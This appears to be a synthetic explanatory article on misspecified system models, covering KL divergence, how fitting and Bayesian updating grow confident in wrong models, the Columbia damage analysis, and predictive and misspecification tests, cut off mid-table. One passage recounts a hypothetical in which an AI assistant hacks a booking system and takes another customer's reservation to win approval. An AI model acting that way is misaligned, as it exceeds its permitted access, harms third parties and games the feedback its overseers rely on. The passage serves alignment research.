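# Misspecified system models: correcting errors after failure and anticipating them in advance

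## What a misspecified model of a system is

A system model is a simplified description of a system and its surroundings, which people use to predict, design or control the system. A formula for how far a beam bends under load and a weather simulation are both system models. Some models are built into other things and go unnoticed. Every control system contains a model of whatever it controls, as the software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in Surfing Complexity's *Model error*, and ordinary programs contain assumptions about the people who use them.

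A model is misspecified when no choice of parameter values would make it match the true process. Statisticians coined the term, but engineers and climate scientists mostly say "model discrepancy" or "model inadequacy". Analysis or testing reveals some of these errors before anyone depends on the model, while others go unnoticed until a prediction turns out wrong or the system fails.

### Families and parameters

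In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions (Cosma Shalizi, *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, 2026). Suppose an engineer assumes that a beam's deflection is proportional to the load on it, give or take some measurement error. The constant of proportionality is the model's parameter, θ. Each value of θ gives one distribution of readings, $P_\theta$, and the family is all of these distributions together. Fitting the model, which engineers often call calibration, means using measurements to choose θ.

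Some parameters are physical. They represent something in the world, such as the rate at which an object heats up, and have a true value whether or not anyone models it. Others are tuning parameters, which modellers adjust to improve the fit. Because tuning parameters have no true value, only a physical parameter can have a wrong value in the strict sense.

### Wrong value, wrong structure, wrong conditions

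*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) uses a toy machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line, work = β × effort, and the machine's true efficiency β is 0.65. But friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the machine delivers 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) for an effort of x. At an effort of 4, the model predicts 2.6 units of work even with the correct β, but the machine delivers about 2.17.

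If someone sets β to 0.7 by mistake, the prediction rises to 2.8 and the total error is about 0.63. Of this, 0.2 comes from the wrong parameter value and would disappear if β were corrected. The remaining 0.43 comes from the model's structure, which omits friction. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, call the first part parametric discrepancy and the second, which remains even at the true parameter value, intrinsic discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan made the same distinction in a 2001 paper on calibration, which UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes. They wrote that even with no uncertainty about the parameters, the prediction will not equal the true value.

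This calculation is possible only because O'Hagan specified both the model and the truth, and an engineer who has only measurements cannot do it. For any β, some correction curve makes the straight line agree perfectly with the machine, so the data alone cannot show how much of the misfit comes from β and how much from the missing friction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, conclude that only meaningful prior knowledge about the discrepancy can separate the two. Fitting also tends to turn a structural error into a parameter error. Given unlimited data at efforts between 2 and 6, the best straight line has a slope of 0.529 instead of the true 0.65, because the slope compensates for the missing friction.

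A model can also be accurate where its builders tested it and wrong elsewhere. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model's "domain of validation" as the region of inputs for which its output compares well with reality or with another trusted reference. Most models will still produce a number for inputs outside that region, and the number may be correct, but nobody has grounds for thinking it is.

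One example is Crater, a program that engineers wrote during the Apollo programme to estimate damage from micrometeoroids and later adapted to the heat-resistant tiles under the space shuttle. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that an engineer then ran Crater on a piece estimated to be 400 times larger than the program's validated inputs. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overstated the damage in calibration tests. But those tests used small projectiles, so the engineers were also extrapolating when they allowed for the model's error. They relied mainly on judgment to assess the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. According to the accident board's findings, published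 by Spaceflight Now, the foam had critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing. Columbia broke up on re-entry and its crew of seven died.

### The formal definition, and a measure of how wrong

Write $P^*$ for the true distribution, the one that actually generates the data. The model is misspecified when $P^*$ is not in the family:

$$P^* \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

Here Θ is the set of values the parameter may take. *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* gives the same definition for machine learning, where the family is called the "hypothesis space". Misspecification means that this space does not contain the truth, so even its best member differs from the truth. A wrong parameter value alone is not misspecification, because the family still contains the right distribution and more data can lead to it.

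The definition gives a yes or no. To ask how wrong a model is, statisticians often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If the two distributions have densities $p^*$ and $p_\theta$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \int p^*(x)\, \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, dx$$

The divergence is the average, over observations drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each observation was under the truth than under the model. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) prove that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They also show that for two bell curves with the same spread σ and different means, the divergence is the squared gap between the means divided by 2σ². If a forecast centres on 20 degrees,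 the truth centres on 22 and both have a spread of 2, the divergence is 4/8, or 0.5. Doubling the gap to 4 degrees would quadruple the divergence to 2.

Swapping the two distributions usually changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, a coin might land on its edge once in a hundred tosses and otherwise land heads or tails equally often, while the model allows only heads and tails. The divergence as measured above is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an outcome that happens. If the two distributions are swapped, it is about 0.01.

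Shalizi notes that as observations accumulate, the chance of failing to detect that a model is false shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. When every model in a family is wrong, fitting usually ends up at the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

### Nearly every useful model is misspecified

A model family with a handful of parameters includes only a tiny fraction of all possible distributions, and there is no particular reason to expect it to include the true one. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, hold that a simulation will differ from reality however complex it becomes, because some features are too complicated to include, the equations need approximate solutions, and the model works at a different scale from the system. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*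 (2023) describes the misspecified simulator as the most common situation in calibration.

The statistician George Box summarized this in the slogan "all models are wrong but some are useful". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces it to papers from 1976 and 1978. The 1976 paper also has a less famous line, reproduced by EPFL, that is more useful to an engineer. Box writes that the scientist should be "alert to what is importantly wrong" and not worry about mice when there are tigers about. In a 1987 textbook quoted by Today in Science History, Box and Norman Draper ask of models "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful"?

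Some model errors are clearly too small to matter much. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) compares a simulator called MFIX with measurements from a fluidized bed, a vessel in which rising gas makes solid particles behave like a liquid. The simulator's structural error was statistically significant but small, about 0.05 kilopascals on a pressure drop of 0.72, or roughly 7%. The paper describes this as negligible for practical purposes. In *Induced replication and the assessment of models* (2026), the model assumes that outcomes in pairs of treated and untreated people follow exponential distributions, when they actually follow the closely related Weibull distribution. The paper's test has trouble detecting this error, but using the wrong model does little harm.

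Unlike this one, some errors that are hard to detect are harmful, because the data that would reveal an error and the decision that depends on the model may concern different conditions.

### A beam that bends too far

An engineer models a beam's deflection, in millimetres, as proportional to the load in tonnes, and measures it at loads up to 10 tonnes. The readings fit the line "deflection = load" very closely. The actual deflection is x for loads x up to 10 tonnes, and x + (x − 10)² for heavier loads.

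| Load (tonnes) | Model's prediction (mm) | True deflection (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 15 | 15 | 40 |

More readings below 10 tonnes do not help distinguish the straight line from the true curve, because both give every such reading exactly the same probability. The KL divergence between them at those loads, which sets the rate at which detection improves, is zero. The true curve also has no kink at 10 tonnes to serve as a warning, because its slope there is still exactly 1. The same readings fit infinitely many other curves equally well, including one on which the beam snaps at 11 tonnes.

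At 12 tonnes, by contrast, the divergence is 4²/2, or 8, if measurement error has a spread of 1 millimetre. A single reading would land about four spreads from the prediction, so the error is easy to find by testing at that load.

Whether the engineer's model is misspecified depends on the loads it has to cover. If it only has to cover loads up to 10 tonnes, it is correctly specified, because the family contains the truth, at θ = 1. If it has to cover loads up to 12 tonnes, it is misspecified, because no straight line through zero passes through both 10 at 10 tonnes and 16 at 12. So "wrong structure" and "used outside its conditions" can describe the same mistake. Economists make a related distinction. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) calls a model statistically misspecified if the distribution of the observed data rejects it, and shows that a model can pass that test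 and still be wrong about the quantity the economist wants to know. Similarly, the beam model fits every reading the engineer has but is wrong at 12 tonnes.

O'Hagan's machine behaves similarly. When the straight-line model was given a flexible correction term and fitted to data on efforts up to 4, its predictions within that range improved as data accumulated. At an effort of 6, more data made no difference, and at higher efforts the predictions got worse. The machine is the easier of the two cases because its curve bends everywhere, so enough readings within the range would eventually reveal the bend.

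Extrapolation can still work. Li and Xiong report accurate predictions for the mirrors in chip-making machines at temperatures far beyond those in their training data. But their method needs assumptions about the discrepancy, such as its average size over chosen parts of the tested range, and it improves predictions when those assumptions help it recover the true physical parameters. The beam's engineer already has the right slope for light loads, where the discrepancy is zero, but has no information about heavy loads. That information would have to come from a heavier test or from knowledge of the material.

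### Known and unknown errors, before and after failure

Goldstein and colleagues separate processes that modellers know they have left out from shortcomings that come from the limits of their understanding. The first kind is a known misspecification, and the model's users can widen their margins or refuse to apply the model where the omission matters. An unknown misspecification is an error that nobody using the model has identified, like the beam's extra bending. In the extreme case, it involves a possibility that nobody had thought of.

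People may know about an error and still not act on it. According to Today, Boeing engineers told NASA during Columbia's flight that the "flight condition is significantly outside the test database", but still ruled out concern about foam hitting the carbon panels. The accident board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions behind the damage analysis, or their uncertainties, to the mission's managers.

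Suppose the beam carries a crane. The crane lifts 12 tonnes, the beam sags 16 millimetres and the crane jams. The engineers measure the beam again, find the curve and replace the formula. This is correction after failure, which means finding and repairing a model error because a prediction or the system itself has failed. Anticipation means finding the error, or guarding against it, before deployment, when the system goes into real use and its failures have real consequences. The engineers could have loaded a spare beam to 15 tonnes in a yard. The prediction would have failed there too, but before anyone relied on the beam, so the test counts as anticipation. The engineers could also have barred loads above 10 tonnes, which guards against the error without finding it.

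Failures vary widely in severity. A forecast of 20 degrees on a day that reaches 23 is a failure, but it does almost no harm. Hochstein's examples range from a misfiled phone number to the financial crisis of 2008 and the formula Wall Street had used to estimate its risks. In the first example, a phone's software assumed that contact details in a text message belonged to the sender. It saved a journalist's number under an official's name, and the journalist ended up in a White House group chat.

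Columbia is at the far end of that range, and NASA's response involved both correction and anticipation. The disaster prompted NASA to develop a standard for models and simulations, which it began in May 2005 and issued in July 2008. The standard is meant to inform people making critical decisions of a model's weaknesses before they decide.

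## Why a wrong model can gain confidence as data accumulate

More readings did not help the beam's engineer, because they all came from loads at which the wrong formula gave accurate results. Even data from conditions where the model is wrong may not correct it or make its users less sure of it, because the standard ways of fitting a model only compare members of its family with one another. As data accumulate, one member usually comes to fit clearly better than the rest and the reported uncertainty shrinks, whether or not any member is close to the truth.

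### Where fitting ends up

Maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting, picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Bayesian updating starts with a prior, which gives each value some probability, and reweights every value by how probable it makes the data, producing the posterior. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Robert Berk, 1966) describes how the posterior behaves when the model family does not contain the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Halbert White, 1982) gives a general account of maximum likelihood in the same situation.

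Both results rest on the same calculation. After n independent observations, each value of θ has a score, the average log probability it gave to what happened:

$$\ell_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

With enough observations, this average approaches its expected value under the true distribution, which splits into two parts:

$$\ell_n(\theta) \;\to\; E^*[\log p^*(x)] \;-\; D_{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

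The first part is the same for every θ, so in the long run the θ with the highest score is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and maximum likelihood converges to it. If the family contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and fitting finds the truth. The argument also holds when the family doesn't contain the truth, so maximum likelihood then converges to the wrong model with the smallest divergence.

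For Bayesian updating, the odds between two parameter values are

$$\frac{\text{posterior}(\theta_1)}{\text{posterior}(\theta_2)} = \frac{\text{prior}(\theta_1)}{\text{prior}(\theta_2)} \times e^{\,n[\ell_n(\theta_1) - \ell_n(\theta_2)]}$$

For large n, the exponent is about n times the gap between the two divergences. If θ₁ is closer to the truth by 0.01 and the prior odds are even, the odds in its favour are typically around 22,000 to one after 1,000 observations and nearly 500 million to one after 2,000. Berk proved that the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of values. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that these are the values with the smallest KL divergence, and that most well-behaved families have only one.

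The exponent depends only on the difference between the two divergences, not on their absolute size. Confidence can therefore grow just as fast when the family's best member is terrible as when it is nearly perfect.

### Two outcomes and one bell curve

Suppose outcomes fall near −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each point. An analyst models them with a single normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean μ. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is about 1.61 + μ²/2, so the best-fitting mean is zero. With a flat prior, the posterior for μ after n observations has a standard deviation of 1/√n. After 10,000 observations, the analyst reports a mean of about zero, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01.

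| Observations | Reported mean | Outcomes within 0.5 of zero, according to the model | Outcomes within 0.5 of zero, true expected number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 ± 0.1 | 38 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 3,830 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.001 | 383,000 | 0.3 |

A divergence of 1.61 is large. If the true distribution were one of the candidates, ten observations would typically favour it over the best normal curve by about ten million to one. But the true distribution is not a candidate, and every member of the family has the same 1.61, so the divergence cancels out of every comparison between them. A histogram or any other simple predictive check would expose the error, but Bayesian updating does not include such a check.

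The reported mean is correct, since the long-run average is zero, and ±0.01 is about the right margin for it. This is consistent with White's result that the estimate always has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the right value of the quantity someone cares about. The model is safe for an insurer who pays out the sum of 10,000 such outcomes, but not for anyone who has to prepare for the next outcome. *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* gives an example in which a lane splits in two and a car's software represents the possible paths by a single normal distribution. The software predicts the mean of the two paths and steers the car between the lanes. Data from more drivers would only make the estimate of that midpoint more precise.

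In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), Shalizi uses nearly the same set-up, but gives each cluster a spread of 1. The data then have a variance of 2, while the model fixes the variance at 1. As data accumulate, the Bayesian still becomes "dogmatically certain" of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

### When the margin of error is wrong too

In Shalizi's version the margin for the mean is also wrong. After 10,000 observations the analyst reports ±0.01, but the average of that many observations varies by about ±0.014. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the general rule. In large samples the posterior is close to a bell curve with variance 1/(nV), where V measures how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum. The estimate's actual variance from one sample to the next is J/(nV²), where J is the variance,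 under the truth, of the slope of log p_θ at the best-fitting θ. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two formulas agree.

For the normal model with variance 1, V is 1 and J is the true variance σ². If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% interval for the best-fitting mean contains that mean only about 49% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is too wide and almost never misses. More data do not correct the coverage in either case, because the reported and correct margins shrink at the same rate.

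White derived statistics that remain valid under misspecification, and researchers now routinely use "robust standard errors" for this purpose. These correct the margin of error but don't change the estimate. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that a large gap between robust and ordinary standard errors is a warning about the model. They write that assuming everything else in the analysis is unbiased "requires considerable optimism".

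Berk also showed that the posterior may never converge if several members are equally close to the truth. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, illustrates this with a fair coin and two models, one with a 45% chance of heads and the other with 55%. The models are equally wrong, so the odds between them should be even. But 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of about 500 million to one in favour of the 55% model. With 4,950 heads, the odds favour the 45% model just as strongly. As tosses accumulate, the analyst almost always becomes certain of one model, but which one is a matter of chance. Giordano suspects that this overconfidence is a consequence of using a method that can eventually separate models however slightly they differ, and expects something similar when analysts choose which variables to include in a regression.

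### Good predictions, wrong hidden quantities

Many models estimate something nobody observes directly, such as how strongly a drug acts or what a customer wants. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that a misspecified model can predict observations well and still get these hidden quantities wrong. One of his examples is a model of drink purchases that omits temperature. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, so if another variable in the data happens to correlate with warm weather, the model will attribute the preference to that variable.

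Suppose a shop sells lemonade for $2 in winter and $1.50 in summer. It sells 100 bottles a day in winter and 300 in summer, entirely because of the weather. Fitting a model with price as the only input gives an estimate of 40 extra bottles for every 10 cents off. The model will predict sales correctly as long as the shop keeps to this pattern, and each additional year of data will narrow the margin of error around that estimate. Then the owner cuts the price to $1.50 in January. The model predicts 300 bottles a day, but the shop still sells 100, and its daily takings fall from $200 to $150.

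The model was accurate only while discounts coincided with warm weather, and the owner's decision separated them. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits the noise. Here data are plentiful, but the best-fitting model in the family depends on the situation. Likewise, the best slope for O'Hagan's machine is about 0.605 for efforts between 0 and 2, instead of 0.529. More data would make either estimate more precise but no closer to the true efficiency.

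Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many situations, including those an intervention would create. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody has data from situations that never occurred.

The hidden quantity can also be a person's goal. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan describes systems that learn people's goals from their feedback. Such a system needs a model of how people choose. In the simplest model, people approve of whatever serves their goals. Dragan imagines asking an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with Dragan's. Dragan sees only that she has a reservation, and gives a thumbs-up.

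The approval shows only that Dragan liked what was visible, but the simple model of choice treats it as evidence that Dragan is happy with whatever the assistant did. People also approve of things they would rather not want. A person with an addiction may reward an assistant that feeds the addiction and mark down one that helps them quit. In both cases the inferred goal predicts the next thumbs-up very well, so more such feedback makes the model more confident in the wrong goal. Dragan cites an experiment in which researchers knew the true goal and trained a system on human ratings. The ratings rose while performance on the true goal fell.

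### Ignoring the data that would reveal the error

Berk's Bayesian uses every observation, but people ignore some, and which ones they ignore depends on what they already believe. In one experiment, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) cites this study to support a theory of how wrong models persist.

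In the theory, a person starts with a model that rules out the truth, updates by Bayes' rule, and attends only to data that could improve a decision if the model were right. Unlike Berk's Bayesian, this person can abandon the model, and does so when the data they have noticed become overwhelmingly less probable under it than under a better alternative. An error is "attentionally stable" if the noticed data never lead the person to abandon the model, even when the alternative is true. The theory covers only errors that full attention would expose. It also assumes that people can see how the options they rejected turned out, so any failure to learn comes from inattention rather than missing data.

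In one of the paper's examples, a patient has frequent colds, 60% of which clear up quickly with or without medicine. The patient is certain that only 20% would do so without it, but is unsure how well the medicine works. The patient therefore tracks only the treated colds and correctly estimates that 60% of them clear up quickly. The patient concludes that the medicine adds 40 percentage points, and will keep buying it as long as it costs less than 40% of what a quick recovery is worth. Tracking more treated colds makes the 60% estimate more precise but can't correct the mistaken belief about untreated ones.

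People discover an error by accident when they investigate a question they consider worth asking and come across data that contradict their model. Suppose the patient were unsure whether the untreated rate was one in eight or one in four, and the choice depended on the answer. They would start counting untreated colds and find a rate that neither figure could explain. So someone who is certain may stay wrong longer than someone who is unsure, even if the certain person's error is larger. An experiment by Esponda and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who had to learn the details of a prediction problem from experience were more likely to correct a common reasoning error than people who received some of those details in advance.

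Financial accounts can also make someone more confident in a wrong model. A bagel seller who misjudges demand at the price he charges will notice, because his profits will differ from what he expected. If he misjudges demand at a higher price that he rarely or never charges, his profits will match his expectations and he may never find out, even if this error costs him more. The economist Steven Levitt studied a real bagel seller who chose sensible quantities but poor prices, and found the pricing mistake in the seller's records.

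Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any misspecified model of the kind they study, some decision problem exists in which the error is harmful and still persists. If someone hands decisions to an algorithm that applies the same wrong model, the error can persist more easily because they no longer need to look at the data. A newcomer can help reveal the error even if they share it. For example, a consultant who does not know whether demand is high or low has to examine sales at several prices, and may notice the seller's mistake while doing so.

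The theory probably overstates how much people can ignore. The paper acknowledges that a man with an endless supply of baldness cure may still notice that he is bald. The theory is more convincing for patterns that appear only across many unremarkable events, such as the proportion of colds that clear up on their own.

### Does a more flexible model solve the problem?

One objection is that these models were too rigid. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay argues that a sufficiently capable learner would not keep fitting a straight line to an obvious parabola, but would try other curves until one fitted.

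This is right in the two-outcome example. A family that also allows mixtures of two bell curves contains the truth, so the 1.61 no longer cancels and the single bell curve loses almost immediately. The reply also has more general support. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) considers priors that give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Only one such prior is known to produce a posterior that fails to converge to the true distribution in the usual strong sense, and it relies on an intricate family of rapidly oscillating curves.

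Whether a flexible model family solves this problem depends on whether it includes the truth. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) divides a predictor's error into three parts: irreducible noise, error from limited data and computing time, and the gap between the best predictor in the family and the best possible predictor. More data reduce the second part but not the third. The spread of a Bayesian posterior, which many systems use as their measure of uncertainty, reflects only the second part, so some decision rules allow for misspecification separately.

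Lahlou and colleagues demonstrate this with a Gaussian process, a flexible method of fitting curves. They fitted it to points on either side of a gap, and the true curve in the gap went well outside the method's margin of uncertainty. After they added five more points, the estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere.

Neural networks can in principle approximate almost any function, but *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* points out that training may not find the right one, and that the network may need an impractically large number of units. Lahlou and colleagues add that limited computing time and techniques that keep a network from fitting noise restrict which functions it can learn in practice. The best model in a larger family is also harder to find, so with a fixed amount of data a larger family can do worse. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic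 Foundations for Machine Learning*, note that larger models trained on more data keep improving, and infer that the processes behind the data are more complex than any of the models. This suggests that flexibility helps but has not yet removed the misspecification.

Even a family of models with infinitely many parameters can exclude the truth. According to *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), if the truth lies at some distance from such a family, the posterior still puts all its weight inside the family. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case, which Grünwald and Langford found in a classification problem. The infinite family had so many bad members that the posterior kept most of its weight on one or another of them forever, instead of on the best one. With only two candidates, the posterior eventually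 concentrates on the one closer to the truth, though misspecification can delay this.

Other errors come from the kind of data available, and using a larger family of models does not correct them by itself. If the shop adds temperature to its sales model, the family contains the truth. But every warm day in the records was also a discount day, so weather and price explain the sales equally well. The flexible model still helps, because a careful analyst using it would report that the effect of price is unknown instead of giving a precise wrong figure. The shop could separate the two effects by offering a few discounts in January, but not by collecting more years of the same pattern.

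Dragan similarly recommends that systems that learn goals keep track of all the goals that fit the feedback instead of committing to one. This helps with accidental correlations, as when a system concludes that people liked an answer for its emojis. It does not help if the feedback is systematically biased and the system takes it at face value. Dragan would have objected to the stolen reservation after learning how the assistant got it, but the system received only the thumbs-up.

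## Detecting a wrong model from its failed predictions

Fitting only ranks the models within a family, so detecting that the whole family is wrong requires comparing its predictions with what happened.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the observed data with data that the fitted model would generate. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Simulate many data sets of the same size from the fitted model. A Bayesian draws a new parameter value from the posterior for each one, so that the simulations reflect the remaining uncertainty about the parameter.
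3. Choose a statistic, meaning a number that summarizes a data set, such as its average or its largest value.
4. Calculate the statistic for the real data and for every simulated data set, and compare them. The share of simulated data sets with a value at least as extreme as the real one is the p-value. A tiny p-value means that the model almost never produces data like these.

The analyst in the two-outcome example fitted a normal curve with variance 1 to outcomes clustered tightly around −1 and +1. With 10,000 observations, three possible checks would give roughly the following results.

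| Statistic | 95% of simulated data sets | Real data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0 | Pass |
| Variance | 0.97 to 1.03 | 1.01 | Pass |
| Share of outcomes within 0.5 of zero | 37% to 39% | 0% | Fail |

The check on the mean could not have failed, because fitting had already set the model's mean to match the data. The variance check passes because the data's variance happens to be close to 1. Only the third statistic detects the empty space in the middle, and ten observations are enough, because ten draws from the fitted curve would all miss that central band less than 1% of the time. With a million observations the variance check would fail too, but changing the model's variance from 1 to 1.01 would not fix the important error, which is that the model predicts values in the middle.

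A check can find only the kinds of error that affect the statistic it uses. *When models fail* (Romero-Shaw, Thrane and Lasky, 2022) illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of 11 points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have nearly the same means, variances, correlation and best-fitting line. On a graph, one follows a curve, and in another a single outlier creates the whole apparent relationship. A check based on any of the shared statistics can't tell the four sets apart, so the paper recommends plotting the data before calculating anything.

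How the data are arranged also affects whether a wrong model can be detected. In one demonstration, Romero-Shaw and colleagues, who work on gravitational waves, fit a short pulse with a model of slightly the wrong shape. They then subtract the fitted pulse from the data, which should leave residuals that look like pure noise. The misfit is hard to see in a plot of the residuals against time, but a plot by frequency shows a peak far outside the range that the noise model allows.

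Sometimes the first sign of a misspecified model is an estimate that shifts beyond its earlier margin of error as data accumulate. Astronomers once modelled black hole masses with a distribution that had a sharp upper cut-off, and their estimate of the cut-off proved unstable when a second catalogue of detections arrived. According to Romero-Shaw and colleagues, the estimate settled down with a more complicated distribution. They also warn against reading too much into one strange observation, since every catalogue has a most extreme member. A model may pass all of their recommended tests and still be misspecified.

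### Testing the assumptions one by one

Misspecification testing starts from a list of the model's assumptions. An ordinary hypothesis test assesses which parameter values within an assumed family of models agree with the data. *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) describes a misspecification test as checking whether the data could be typical of that family at all. Mayo and Spanos (2004) had already distinguished this from model selection, which chooses a model from within an assumed family.

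The simplest normal model assumes that the readings follow a normal curve, have a constant mean and variance, and are independent of one another. Spanos compares two data sets of 100 readings, with means of 3.21 and 3.28 and similar margins of error. By the usual standards the second study replicates the first, and both data sets pass a test for normality. Spanos then counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of similar readings. Independent readings should produce about 51 runs. The first data set has 50, but the second has 32, too few to attribute to chance. The readings in the second data set depend on the ones before them, so its reported margin of error is unreliable.

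A test for dependence works only if the readings are in the right order. Spanos describes a set of exam scores that look independent when listed alphabetically. When listed in seating order, the scores rise and fall in irregular waves, which Spanos attributes to cheating.

For more elaborate models, Spanos recommends auxiliary regressions, in which the analyst tries to predict the residuals from things the model left out, such as the date or the previous reading. If the model is adequate, none of these should help.

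A wrong model can fit the data closely, so these tests are needed even when the fit is good. In a simulation by Spanos and McGuirk, an outcome rose by 0.5 for every one-unit increase in an input and also drifted upwards over time. For each of 10,000 data sets of 100 observations, they fitted a line that ignored the drift. The estimated slope averaged 1.99 instead of 0.5, yet the line appeared to explain 99.5% of the variation. A test that should have rejected the true slope in only 5% of the data sets rejected it in all of them.

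Spanos warns against two misreadings of test results. A model that passes may still be wrong, because the test may have had little chance of detecting its error. A model that fails is wrong, barring a false alarm, but this doesn't necessarily make the alternative used in the test right. Spanos considers accepting a wrong model more dangerous than rejecting a good one, since a modeller can still discover a mistaken rejection while revising the model. The remedy is to use several tests that are sensitive to different errors.

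Critics object that the procedure is circular, because each test has assumptions of its own. Spanos replies that a test's false-alarm rate depends only on the assumptions of the model under test, so a rejection needs no further premises. This defence is good for rejections but weaker for passes, because a test's ability to detect one broken assumption can depend on whether the others hold.

### A test that builds its own alternatives

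All of these methods need someone to think of the right statistic or assumption. They can also take a lot of computation. Geophysicists, for example, reconstruct the rock underground from the travel times of seismic waves, and they must solve an equation for how the waves spread each time they evaluate their model. A check that reuses the data from the fit tends to miss errors in the model too often, and correcting for this means refitting the model to many simulated data sets.

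Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, propose a test that generates its own alternatives. It fits the same model in two ways. Ordinary Bayesian updating scores each parameter value separately and ends up concentrated near the best one. The other fit looks for a blend of parameter values whose combined prediction suits the data. If Q gives the weight on each value of θ, the two fits minimize

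$$-\sum_i \int \log p_\theta(x_i)\, dQ(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_i \log \int p_\theta(x_i)\, dQ(\theta)$$

plus the same penalty for departing from the prior. The only difference is whether the averaging over θ comes after the logarithm or before it. If the model is correct, the two fits converge on the same predictions. If it is wrong, the blend usually stays spread out, because several wrong curves together can cover the data better than one. The test statistic measures the gap between the two sets of predictions. To learn how large a gap could arise by chance, the researchers simulate data from the fitted model and repeat both fits each time.

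In simulations, the test detected errors in three simple regression models. As the sample size grew from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the gap expected by chance shrank while the gap due to misspecification stayed about the same, so the error became easier to detect. Errors were harder to detect in models with more parameters. The researchers fitted sums of 5, 20 and 50 sine waves to a curve that oscillates infinitely fast near zero, which no such sum can match. The test still rejected the model with 50 parameters, but by a smaller margin. A likely reason is that a model with more parameters can fit more of the data, which leaves less error to detect.

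The full test was too slow for the seismic problem, so Liu and colleagues compared the two fits by eye, using artificial data from 16 sensors. The fits looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions and clearly different when the positions were wrong. This comparison takes only about twice as much computation as the ordinary analysis.

The method works only if some blend fits better than any single member, and it would miss the error in the two-outcome example. Every blend of normal curves with variance 1 is wider than a single such curve, which is already about as wide as the data, so blending would barely improve the fit. In Shalizi's version of the example, where each cluster has a spread of 1, an even blend of two curves centred on −1 and +1 matches the true distribution exactly, so the method should find the error easily.

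### How long detection takes

Suppose someone knows the true distribution $p^*$ and wants to detect, as observations arrive one at a time, that the model p is wrong. After each observation they update the likelihood ratio

$$R_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p^*(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the expected value of $R_n$ is never more than 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This makes α the false-alarm rate. If the model is wrong, log $R_n$ grows on average by D per observation, where D is the KL divergence from the truth to the model. The alarm therefore comes after about

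$$n \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

observations. This is the sequential test that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate can have a shorter average wait than this formula gives. If the model is a whole family, D is the divergence to its closest member, so the best-fitting wrong model sets the pace. With α = 0.001, log(1/α) is about 6.9, which gives these waits:

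| Error | D | Observations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
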